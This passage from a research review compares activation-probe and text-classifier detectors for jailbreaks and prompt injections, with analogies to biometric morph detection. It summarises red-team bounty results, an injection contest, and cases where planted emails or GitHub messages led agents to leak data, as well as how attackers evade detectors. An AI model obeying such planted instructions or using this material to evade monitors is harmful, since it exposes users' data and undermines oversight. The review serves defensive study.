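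The term "adaptive" overstates what these attacks did, since the rewriting model made one attempt at each request without using the detector's response. The researchers had tried giving it feedback over several turns, but this worked no better than repeating the first attempt.

The probe's lead on known jailbreaks also depends on its threshold. At the setting in the table, it flagged more than twice as many ordinary short prompts as Flash did. Kramár and colleagues also report that, at a stricter setting, the same type of probe flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts, about the same as Flash. At that setting, it missed 7.7% of known jailbreaks, only slightly fewer than Flash, and 69.6% of the adaptive prompts. But it flagged only 2% of the harmless security questions, compared with 14% for Flash, so it would probably interrupt security professionals less often.

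In the paper's results table, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro have the lowest overall errors, at 2.04% and 2.21%, and the best probe has 2.38%. This contradicts the paper's occasional claim that its best probes outperform all of the language models. The gap is too small to establish a ranking, because the error bars are wide and most overlap. The probes' error bars show how much the result depends on the random starting values used in training, while Flash's reflect the limited number of test prompts.

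The overall figures also seem to give missed attacks less weight than the paper states. Its formula gives a weight of 50 to the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts, 5 to the miss rate, and 2 to the false alarm rate on security questions, but the published totals match a weight of 2 for misses. With the stated weights, the probe's overall error would be about 4.2% and Flash's about 3.1%, which favours Flash somewhat more than the published totals do.

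### Classifiers built for different jobs

Publicly available text classifiers vary much more than these two studies might suggest. *When Benchmarks Lie* compared several of them with a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, using about 105,000 prompts. The probe was always tested on a dataset it had not been trained on. Llama Guard is Meta's classifier for harmful content, and Prompt Guard 2 is its classifier for jailbreaks and injections. The table gives the percentage of attacks caught.

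| Detector | Plainly harmful requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 97.4 | 28.9 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7 | 48.5 |
| Llama model asked to judge the prompt | 85.8 | 60.0 |
| Probe, threshold 0.5 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| Probe, threshold 0.9 | 64.7 | 59.5 |

At the lower threshold, the probe caught jailbreaks that Llama Guard missed, and these made up at least 42% of all the jailbreaks in the test. The probe was much worse than Llama Guard at recognising plainly harmful requests, the task Llama Guard was built for. At the higher threshold, the probe no longer beat the Llama judge on jailbreaks. The detectors don't all have the same false-alarm rate at these thresholds, so the table can't show which is best overall.

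The same study also tested two smaller classifiers fine-tuned to detect prompt injections. One caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. The other flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught none of the plainly harmful requests.

### Combining the two cheaply

A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost per token as

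2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations

A text classifier with 4 billion weights needs about two operations per weight, or 8 billion per token, which is roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe needs. The ratio depends on the size of the classifier and how much the probe reads. David and Fomin cite an estimate that a probe needs about a million times less computation than a separate language model. All these figures exclude the computation that produces the hidden states, which the probe reuses.

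The low cost makes it practical to run the probe on everything and the classifier on only a small share of traffic. This arrangement is a cascade. In Anthropic's version, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange. If the score is high enough, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Suppose the system blocks anything with a combined score above zero. An attack that scores 5 on the probe and −1 on the classifier gets a combined 2.3, so the system blocks it even though the classifier alone would have let it through. A harmless chemistry question that scores 2 on the probe and −6 on the classifier gets −1.6, so the user receives an answer. The second stage can correct some of the probe's false alarms on science.

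Cunningham and colleagues ran the cascade on Sonnet 4.5's live traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system refused 0.05% of all exchanges. Some of the refused requests may have been real attacks, so the false-alarm rate was at most 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first generation of classifiers.

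Because the probe runs first, the classifier doesn't check exchanges that the probe scores below the escalation threshold, so it can't catch any attacks among them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned that an attacker might need to defeat only the weaker first stage. A low escalation threshold reduces this risk, because an attack then needs a very low probe score to avoid the classifier.

In Google DeepMind's cascade, by contrast, the probe lets through prompts with very low scores and flags those with very high scores. Flash judges the rest, and its verdict replaces the probe's. When Flash judged about 8% of the prompts, the cascade's overall error was lower than either detector's alone. Kramár and colleagues also found a setting that beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. However, these results come from trying different thresholds on the test data, and the error bars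 overlap here too.

A cascade of two detectors can make fewer errors than the stronger detector alone because the first stage removes some harmless inputs that the second would have flagged. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues saw this improvement even without averaging the two scores. The detectors must make different mistakes for this to work, and an attacker who finds a weakness in the first stage could still undo the benefit.

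### What happened when people attacked the system

Anthropic offered rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could get past its defences. The attackers tried to find one method that would work on eight questions about weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was a method that got the protected model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would.

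| System | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost, relative to the previous system (%) | Live traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system (separate prompt and answer classifiers) | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073 |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
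| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The system with a probe had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities and by far the lowest cost. Attackers took 30 hours to find its only vulnerability, and none found a method that got it to answer all eight questions in the required detail. It refused slightly more live traffic than the two systems before it.

Finding only one vulnerability doesn't show that adding the probe made the system more secure. If the probe system had been exactly as vulnerable as the cascade of text classifiers, about 1.7 vulnerabilities would have been expected in 198,000 attempts. Assuming that discoveries are independent random events, the chance of finding one or none would have been about 48%. Even at the previous system's higher rate, the chance would have been about 12%. The campaigns also didn't all target the same Claude model, and Cunningham and colleagues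 changed half of the questions and the rewards before testing the two cascades. The results do support the weaker claim that replacing the first-stage text classifier with a probe that needs much less compute didn't make the system noticeably easier to attack.

Better-equipped attackers may also find jailbreaks that participants in a reward programme miss. No participant found a single method for getting detailed answers to all eight questions from the system protected by the cascade of text classifiers. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

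Anthropic states that probes are "harder to fool" because an attacker can more easily manipulate a model's final output than its internal representations. The red-team attackers faced the probe and the text classifier together, so their results don't show whether the probe alone was harder to fool. They also used Anthropic's programming interface and couldn't see the hidden states. Someone who has a model's weights can design inputs against the probe itself, as Liu and colleagues' fully informed attacker did. *Activation Monitoring* did report that probes withstood attacks better than text classifiers, whatever access the attacker had. But such results may only reflect weak attacks, as Tramèr argued about detectors for adversarial images. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their own methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

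### Deployed detectors since January 2026

Kramár and colleagues' work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. OpenAI followed in July 2026 with "activation classifiers" for two of its three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), if the activations suggest that a harmful answer may be coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it, then continues or stops the answer. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models, whereas a text classifier is easier to move to a new model.

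OpenAI also uses activation classifiers to sort conversations by topic. Conversations about biology or cybersecurity go to a second model that reasons about whether the answer breaks the rules. On deliberately difficult test cases, the whole monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity content. OpenAI doesn't give a false-alarm rate with these figures or separate the activation classifiers' contribution from that of the text-based parts.

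The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours. The jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. The testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of the rules, the second model's reasoning and immediate feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

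For its next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI kept building on these safeguards but put more effort into training the model to refuse harmful requests. A refusal prevents damage even if every detector misses the request. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on how cautiously a company sets its classifiers, as Anthropic's newer ones show. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, came with new classifiers for topics including cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's apps, a less capable Claude model answers when one of them triggers. Anthropic deliberately set a wider safety margin than for earlier models, so the classifiers also block some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had expected many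 false alarms for biologists and had accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. It describes the biology classifiers as "smaller, automated AI systems" but doesn't specify in that description whether any of them read activations. By September, Anthropic reported fewer false alarms for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The 0.05% refusal rate from Sonnet 4.5 applied to a much narrower set of forbidden topics.

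## Can internal signals reveal hidden instructions in documents and images?

Probes on hidden states can catch many prompt injections, including some that text classifiers miss. But several probes with nearly perfect test scores relied partly on where the planted text appeared or how it was formatted. Detecting an injection also doesn't show that the model will obey it.

Hidden instructions matter most for agents, which are models that read emails, web pages and files and then act on a user's behalf. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) describes an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot send out internal data without the user clicking anything. In another case, a message on a public GitHub page led an agent to publish data from its user's private repositories. The paper also reports that Anthropic runs injection probes on the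 material its models read in many of its products.

### Ordinary instructions from the wrong source

Unlike a jailbreak, a prompt injection may ask for something as ordinary as forwarding an email. It counts as an attack only because the instruction came from a document rather than the user. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) compares this distinction to the computer security rule that a region of memory may hold data or runnable code, but never both. The paper uses the term "task drift" for when a model departs from the user's task because of instructions in the data.

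Output-level checks are poorly suited to catching hidden instructions. A harmless request shouldn't trigger a refusal, and a text classifier that sees only the document can't compare it with what the user asked for. Real emails also contain many instructions that people write to one another.

### Subtracting the user's task

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues built a detector called TaskTracker. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email, and the email tells the assistant to forward it to a stranger. TaskTracker runs the model on the user's request u alone and records the hidden state at the last token, h(u). Then it runs the model on the request and the email d together and records h(u, d). A linear probe classifies the difference:

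Δ = h(u, d) − h(u)

A harmless email also changes the hidden state, so the probe has to learn which changes accompany a new instruction. The user's request serves as the baseline, much as the traveller's live picture does in differential morph detection.

In both runs, the researchers added a prompt asking the model to list the requests it was about to carry out, and recorded the hidden state before it wrote anything. The written lists were a poor substitute for the hidden state because models often gave generic answers and sometimes invented instructions.

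The dataset has more than 500,000 examples, mostly built from Wikipedia paragraphs with questions about them. The researchers inserted a second task at the beginning, middle or end of a paragraph. In training, these tasks were harmless questions and exercises. The test set added coding tasks, malicious requests and jailbreaks. Detection using the best layer of each model still had an AUROC of at least 0.99 for all six models.

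One test suggests that the probe detected more than the presence of a question. The researchers wrote clean paragraphs that contained the same questions as the attacks, but as a natural part of the text. In a small model, probes on three later layers scored AUROCs of about 0.99, while probes on two early layers scored 0.62 and 0.58, which is close to guessing.

TaskTracker also did slightly better than two text classifiers on the main test set, with an AUROC of 0.996, compared with 0.988 for Microsoft's Prompt Shields and 0.974 for Meta's Prompt Guard. On about 13,000 harder examples, which included long documents and code, its AUROC fell to 0.934, below Prompt Shields' 0.959. However, Prompt Shields had trained on similar data, and TaskTracker reached 0.989 after retraining on that data.

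"Task drift" may be an imprecise name for what the detector measures. A related version, which measures the distance between the two states, gave similar distances whether or not the model carried out the injected task, so it detects that an instruction has arrived, which is easier than predicting whether the model will follow it. But the distance depends on context. When the researchers asked a model to summarise chat logs full of instructions, firmly telling it to ignore those instructions reduced the average distance from 1.15 to 0.54, about the same as for clean text.

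### A contest with 839 attackers

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) tested TaskTracker in a public contest that ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Participants wrote emails intended to make a simulated assistant send an unauthorised message. They knew how the defences worked, could try as often as they liked, and learned after each attempt whether the detector had caught the email.

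The table shows the share of teams that got past each detector on the level that required stealing data from GPT-4o-mini. It also shows the average number of attempts before a team's first success across all levels in the first phase. For the next two columns, the organisers reran the detectors on every submission that had made the assistant call its email tool. The last column comes from 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron.

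| Detector | Teams that succeeded (%) | Attempts before success | First-phase attacks caught (%) | Second-phase attacks caught (%) | Enron emails flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0 | 89 | 60.4 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 44.0 | 159 | 76.1 | 89.6 | 4.0 |
| TaskTracker on Phi-4 | not used | not used | 88.1 | 99.8 | 5.7 |
| Language model asked to judge | 31.8 | 506 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 5.0 |

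TaskTracker was harder to evade than the text classifier, and the language model judge was harder still. On the second-phase attacks, however, TaskTracker on Phi-4 caught slightly more than the judge did. Reading hidden states therefore had no consistent advantage over having a capable model read the text, although a judge costs more to run.

The comparison with the text classifier is less clear than it looks. The classifier flagged none of the Enron emails, so it might have caught more attacks at a lower threshold without many false alarms. The rerun also used different thresholds from the Enron test, so the table doesn't show how many attacks TaskTracker catches at a 4% false-alarm rate.

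The contest also only partly tested detection from the attacked model's own hidden states. GPT-4o-mini's hidden states aren't public, so in the levels that used it, TaskTracker ran the same emails through Phi-3, an open Microsoft model. In those levels, TaskTracker was a separate classifier using another model's features.

Evading the detectors seems to have weakened the attacks. In the first phase, about 19% of the submissions that a detector caught triggered the email tool, compared with 4% of those that got through. Some of those that got through may not have been real attacks, since participants could send harmless emails to test a detector.

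### Datasets left out of training

*When Benchmarks Lie*, a study by the AI agent security company Zenity, compared jailbreak detectors on 18 public datasets that also covered injections, including instructions planted in emails, code, tables and the results of agents' tool calls. The Llama-3.1-8B probe's AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but fell to 0.912 when the study left each dataset out of training in turn.

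The table gives the results with whole datasets left out, in percent.

| Detector | Injections in emails, code and tables caught | Injections in tool results caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3 | not applicable | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard | 27.4 | not applicable | 3.0 |
| Llama model asked to judge | 7.1 | 21.5 | 4.4 |
| Probe, threshold 0.5 | 66.7 | 99.2 | 6.8 |
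| Probe, threshold 0.9 | 53.1 | 91.5 | 3.7 |

The probe clearly outperforms Llama Guard at a similar false-alarm rate. The judge's 7.1% depends heavily on the wording of its instructions. With other wordings, it caught between 11% and 93% of the injections, but the wording that caught 93% also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset. At a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, the judge caught 46.0% with the best usable wording, and the probe caught 68.2%.

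Results on individual datasets varied much more. The probe caught 71% of the LLMail-Inject attacks and 99% of those in InjecAgent, a set of attacks in tool results. But InjecAgent contains no harmless examples, so a probe could do just as well by flagging everything in that format. A probe on a different model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

The probe also raised many more false alarms on ordinary documents from collections that weren't in its training data. It flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when it had been trained on others from the same collection, but 17.4% when it hadn't. Zenity Labs concedes in *Looking Inside*, its post about the study, that the probe raises too many false alarms to work alone, and suggests using it as part of a larger system.

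### Position, length and formatting

A classifier can separate attacks from harmless examples by an accidental difference in the test data, such as length. In an early version of the data for *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), the attacks were isolated sentences of about 20 words and the harmless examples were documents of about 120, so a classifier could reach nearly perfect accuracy from length alone.

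In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether the latest material an agent had read contained an injection. The agents ran on eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion weights and worked in AgentDojo, a simulation of banking, office work, Slack and travel booking. The probes' AUROCs were 0.934 to 0.979 on applications, attacks and agent instructions absent from training, though the researchers used those same results to choose each model's best layer.

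Kale and Vishwanath showed that a classifier could score almost as well in this kind of test without looking at the model. It used only seven numbers about the conversation, such as the number of messages and the length of the latest document, and reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. Leaving whole applications out of training doesn't solve this problem, because the same clues about position and length appear in the test data.

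They then built stricter comparisons. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" puts a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They also tested harmless instructions addressed to people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The table gives the median percentage flagged across six models at the default threshold. The retrained probe's harmless training examples included clean twins and look-alikes.

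| Test case | Standard probe, familiar applications | Retrained probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Retrained probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80 | 17 | 70 | 6 |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98 | 11 | 94 | 10 |
| Harmless instructions to people | 90 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| Attacks without special formatting | 98 | 96 | 95 | 58 |

The standard probe picked up some evidence of the injection itself, since it ranked attacks above their clean counterparts with an AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications. Better training data and a change in how the researchers fitted the probe raised this to 0.98. In new applications, the retrained probe had far fewer false alarms than the standard one but missed many more of the plainly worded attacks.

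The same training data also helped a simple text filter that uses only word frequencies. It flagged 4% of the look-alikes and separated AgentDojo's attacks from their clean twins at least as well as the probe. When both methods kept their training thresholds in new applications, the probe caught 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent and the filter caught 38%. After the researchers reset the thresholds using normal traffic from the new application, the filter caught 87% and the probe 74%. Much of the probe's initial advantage therefore came from a threshold that transferred better. Kale and Vishwanath didn't compare the probe with a trained text detector such as Prompt Guard, which would have been a tougher test.

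### Present or obeyed?

An agent's hidden states can contain clear evidence of an injection even when the agent follows it. Dong and colleagues had a language model rewrite injections until they fooled two of the agents. Without retraining, the probes separated these attacks from harmless material with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992. The model rewrote the injections to fool the agents, not the probes, so this result doesn't show that the probes would catch attacks designed to evade them.

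They also used the probe to trigger a defence. When the probe's score was high, the system inserted a short warning about injections at the start of the model's reasoning. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to 0% for Qwen3.5-27B.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), of the security company Operant AI, directly compared successful and failed injections in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*. They adapted five methods to the same 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless prompts. One method, *PIShield* (2025), trains a probe on the prompt's last token to distinguish clean prompts from injected ones. Another, Attention Tracker, measures how much the model's attention, the mechanism that draws information from earlier tokens, shifts away from the user's instruction. The table gives AUROC values against the harmless prompts.

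| Method | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Dong and colleagues' probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield was best at catching attacks that the model ignored and much worse at those that worked. A detector can therefore score well overall and still be weak against the attacks that do damage. Gupta and Tembey suggest that signals closer to the point where the model forms its answer carry more information about whether an attack succeeds.

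Wording may explain some of the difference on Gemma, because 234 of its 569 successful attacks were versions rewritten to succeed. But the same pattern appeared on Qwen, where only 53 of the 800 successful attacks were rewritten versions. The methods weren't exact copies of the published detectors, so the table is better evidence about kinds of signal than about how well each detector works.

### Instructions and requests inside images

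An image can also carry an injection, for example as text on a web page that an agent views as a screenshot. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) points out that you can't tell from the image alone whether such text is an attack. An instruction to download a file is part of the task if the user asked the agent to follow the page's directions, but not if the user asked for a summary.

Clues unrelated to meaning can mislead probes here too. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), a probe on an agent that reads screenshots had an AUROC of 0.998 in the main test. Its AUROC was 0.489, no better than guessing, when it had to distinguish visible injections from scrambled control images.

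For jailbreaks in images, *HiddenDetect* measures signs of refusal with a list of words that models often use when refusing, such as "sorry" and "illegal". At each layer, it converts the last token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then calculates the cosine between that list of scores, z, and a list r that has a 1 for each refusal word and a 0 for everything else:

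F = (z·r) / (|z| |r|)

The detector combines F across a range of layers, chosen using six harmful and six harmless examples, and trains no classifier. The table gives average AUROCs on two text datasets and two image datasets.

| Model | Model checks for harm itself | GPT-4V checks for harm | HiddenDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.734 | 0.752 | 0.922 |
| CogVLM | 0.709 | 0.727 | 0.903 |
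| Qwen-VL | 0.654 | 0.674 | 0.826 |

HiddenDetect had the highest score on every dataset, but the image tests were probably too easy. All the harmless images came from MM-Vet, a collection of general questions about pictures, while the attacks used a few distinctive layouts. Some of the examples used to choose the layers also appear to share those layouts. XSTest is a better control because its harmless prompts contain alarming words, but it has no images. HiddenDetect scored 0.868 on it using LLaVA, compared with 0.649 for GPT-4V.

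The method is also poorly suited to many injections. For example, an instruction to forward an email, placed in a screenshot, looks harmless, so the model's hidden states may show no sign of refusal.

Even for harmful requests, one method of reading internal signals can miss an attack that another detects. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested an adapted version of GradSafe, which examines the model's gradients (how its output would respond to small changes in its weights). Against one attack that uses optimised image changes, GradSafe's AUROC on LLaVA was 0.056, meaning it rated the attack as safer than a harmless input in about 94% of comparisons. The paper's own detector, which also uses internal signals, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same attack.

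## How far do the biometric results carry over to language models?

The face results are a better guide to how language-model probes fail than to how well they work. In both fields, probes separate data like their training data almost perfectly and do much worse on data from other sources. But morph detectors have two advantages that jailbreak detectors lack. Whether a photo is a morph is a matter of fact, and a border gate can compare the photo with a live face. Jailbreak attackers can also usually try again after a failed attempt.

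### The same drop on unfamiliar data

The spoof results are ACERs, while Wang and colleagues reported each probe's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts separately. Averaging the miss rate on HarmBench with the false-alarm rate on Dolly gives an error rate equivalent to ACER. Across their 14 combinations of model and training set, this error rate averages about 50%, which is chance, or about 47% with AdvBench in place of HarmBench. The median transfer error of Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues' 30 spoof probes was 41%, so single-source training failed to a similar degree in both fields.

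Training probes on data from more sources helps. *When Benchmarks Lie* trained probes on every dataset but one, and the Llama-3.1-8B probe classified about 82% of the held-out prompts correctly.

The causes look similar too. Face embeddings tend to group by dataset, and a linear classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from Llama's activations 89% of the time. Of the 17 prompt datasets, 11 are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe can get the label right just by recognising the dataset's style. The spoof collections don't have this problem, because each contains both attacks and bona fide images. This doesn't fully explain the gap between familiar and held-out data, which was still 12.5 percentage points on five datasets containing both malicious and harmless prompts. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

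### Bigger models and more varied data

Larger models don't solve the problem in either field. Among the 30 image encoders, larger ones did somewhat better with frozen weights, but this could be chance. The rank correlation between size and average error was −0.36 for spoofs and −0.34 for morphs, and it shrank to −0.11 and −0.19 after fine-tuning.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, AUROC on held-out datasets rose from 0.829 for a model with 2 billion weights to 0.912 for one with 8 billion, then levelled off at 0.920 for 27 billion and 0.910 for 70 billion. These models come from different families, so size isn't the only difference. In Wang and colleagues' tests, probes on the larger Gemma and Llama models caught fewer unfamiliar harmful prompts than probes on the smaller ones.

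Varied training data seems to matter more, but not for every detector. All 30 fine-tuned encoders had lower average morph errors after training on FFHQ's varied photos than after training on FRGC's uniform portraits. When the encoders' weights were frozen, only 14 of the 30 did.

The benefit also depends on what the probe is trained to detect. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could lead to injury, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Each category covered several kinds of conversation. A probe trained on real examples of one kind of high-stakes conversation typically had an AUROC of 0.87 on the other kinds. The AUROC was 0.75 for harmful replies and only 0.59 for instruction-following. Collecting many kinds of conversation was therefore almost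 unnecessary for high-stakes situations but essential for instruction-following.

Within a single kind, 9 to 17 real examples typically produced half of the probe's eventual improvement. If jailbreaks work the same way, a defender could partly repair a probe soon after a new method appears. But nobody wrote Checkervarty's conversations to deceive a model, so this is only a guess.

### What the training labels contribute

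Probes often look better than direct questioning partly because they are trained on labelled attacks. With morphs, a classifier trained on output probabilities closed much of the gap. In the prompt injection tests, a word-frequency filter trained on the same data as a probe matched it on some measures.

Researchers can train the answering model too. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 1,400 labelled examples. They measured F1, which is high only when a detector catches most harmful prompts and most of the prompts it flags are harmful. On two datasets absent from training, the model scored up to 0.687 before fine-tuning, depending on the prompt. It scored 0.668 after being trained to give only a label, and 0.750 after being trained to describe the user's intent before giving the label.

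Supervision helped here in only one format, and only modestly, whereas fine-tuning InternVL3-8B halved its average error on spoofs. Comparing a trained probe with an answering model that has not been trained for the task still understates what that model could do.

### Who decides what is harmful?

Someone has to judge whether a prompt is harmful, whereas the person who builds a morph dataset knows which photos were made by blending two faces. Ferrao and colleagues had six university students label 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, an existing safety dataset, without seeing the original labels. The new label differed from the original for 27.5% of the prompts, with 15.2% changing from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe.

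They also disagreed with one another. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two people agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. The students' kappa was 0.55. If two people each call half the prompts harmful, p_e is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.55 means they agree on 77.5% of the prompts.

A detector that matched the students' labels perfectly would therefore seem only 72.5% accurate against the original labels. These prompts were unusually difficult because Ferrao and colleagues chose ones for which a group of classifiers gave uncertain predictions. The figure doesn't apply to WildGuardMix as a whole, but comparisons between good detectors are likely to depend on difficult prompts.

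Disagreement between labellers varies a lot with the subject. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the samples in BeaverTails, another safety dataset. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, labellers disputed 27% of 525 responses, with an average kappa of 0.31. They agreed much more about physical harm than about pity. Agreement was high for the Arabic prompts in *SalamahBench* (2026), where two people labelling them agreed on 91% to 94% of decisions, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.89.

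Label errors make very low false-alarm rates impossible to verify. If 1% of the prompts labeled harmless in a test are actually harmful, a perfect detector flags them and gets a measured false-alarm rate of 1%. Nobody could use that test to show that a detector meets a limit of 0.1%.

Whether the label describes the prompt or the whole exchange also matters. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses, of which 1,535 were harmful. In a sample of 1,050 pairs, the prompt's label matched one person's judgement of the exchange only 57% of the time and another's 61%, mostly because models had answered malicious prompts safely.

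Face recognition has a similar distinction, since a poor morph may not fool the matcher. An ISO standard (2025) includes a way to measure how well a morphing method can deceive recognition systems. According to iTeh's *Methodologies to evaluate the resistance of biometric systems to morphing attacks*, the standard defines detection error rates separately.

Prompt injections resemble morphs more than jailbreaks do, because whoever planted the instruction knows it is there. But whether an instruction in a document is an attack can still depend on what the user asked for.

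### No trusted photo, and many more attempts

The best evidence that features expose morphs made with different tools comes from comparing the passport photo with a live photo. A chat prompt has no trusted counterpart to compare it with. For prompt injection, the closest equivalent is TaskTracker's baseline, which is the user's own request. But a request to summarise an email shows very little about what the email should contain, whereas a live photo shows whose face should be in the passport.

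Jailbreak detection therefore resembles the single-image setting, where accuracy fell sharply on morphs from unfamiliar software, although the size of the drop may differ.

Language-model attackers can also retry cheaply. If each attempt has an independent chance p of getting through, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failures and companies can ban accounts. A failed attempt to fool a biometric check at a border can lead to arrest, which makes 100 attempts unrealistic. Phones differ less from language models in this respect, because someone can practise in private on a phone of the same model.

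Tests that allow only one message can miss this risk. *Proprietary Problems* (2026), a report from Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared attack success rates in single messages and longer conversations. The rate was as much as 55 percentage points higher in longer conversations for one model, but lower for some others.

### Another network's features or the model's own

Most of the face detectors use features from a separate image encoder, while the deployed language-model probes use features from the model they protect. How well a detector works with a separate encoder therefore doesn't show whether the attacked system's own features contain evidence of manipulation.

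Scherhag and colleagues' morph detector is the closest biometric counterpart to a deployed language-model probe, because it used embeddings from a recognition system that the morphs fooled. But it also depended on the live picture, so its success is weak evidence that a probe given only a prompt would work.

Some language-model detectors, like the face encoders, are separate from the system they protect. *When Benchmarks Lie* notes that users of a closed model can't read its activations and suggests running a smaller open model alongside it. The smaller model is then effectively another text classifier.

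### Who tests the detectors?

Biometrics is furthest ahead in independent testing. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 spoof detectors from 45 developers on images that NIST kept private. Several developers' detectors caught printed photos, replays and flexible silicone masks well, but every detector had high error rates on some other types of attack.

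Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* says NIST reported separate results for nine attack types. For each type, NIST gave the share of attacks missed when a detector flags 1% of bona fide images, and the share of bona fide images flagged when it misses 1% of attacks. According to ID R&D, a company that sells spoof detectors, NIST didn't disclose some of the attack types to participants, so they couldn't tune their software to those types. Paravision's *Understanding NIST FATE Presentation Attack Detection (PAD)* says the published report still doesn't describe six of the nine, because too few developers detected them well.

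No equivalent programme seems to exist for jailbreak or injection detectors as of December 2026. Independent organisations mostly test whole systems:

- MLCommons, an industry consortium, measures how much a model's safety score falls under jailbreak attacks. None of the 39 models it tested kept its original score. The benchmark uses publicly known attacks, so it doesn't test unfamiliar ones.
- FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimates what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak a model reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models in this way.
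- NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has run experiments on how to measure the risk of prompt injection in agents.
- The UK AI Security Institute attacks models together with their safeguards, as it did with GPT-5.6.

These tests can show that a system is vulnerable, but not whether its probe works better than a text classifier. A model that refuses most jailbreaks can do well on them even if its detector is poor.

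Standards for language models are also further behind those for biometrics. MLCommons quotes a passage describing jailbreaks from a forthcoming update to an ISO/IEC standard, but the passage sets no error rates for detectors. ExecutiveGov reports that draft CAISI guidance recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals and avoid overgeneralising from benchmarks. That advice would help here, but it covers AI benchmarks in general.

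| Testing practice | Face detectors | Jailbreak and injection detectors |
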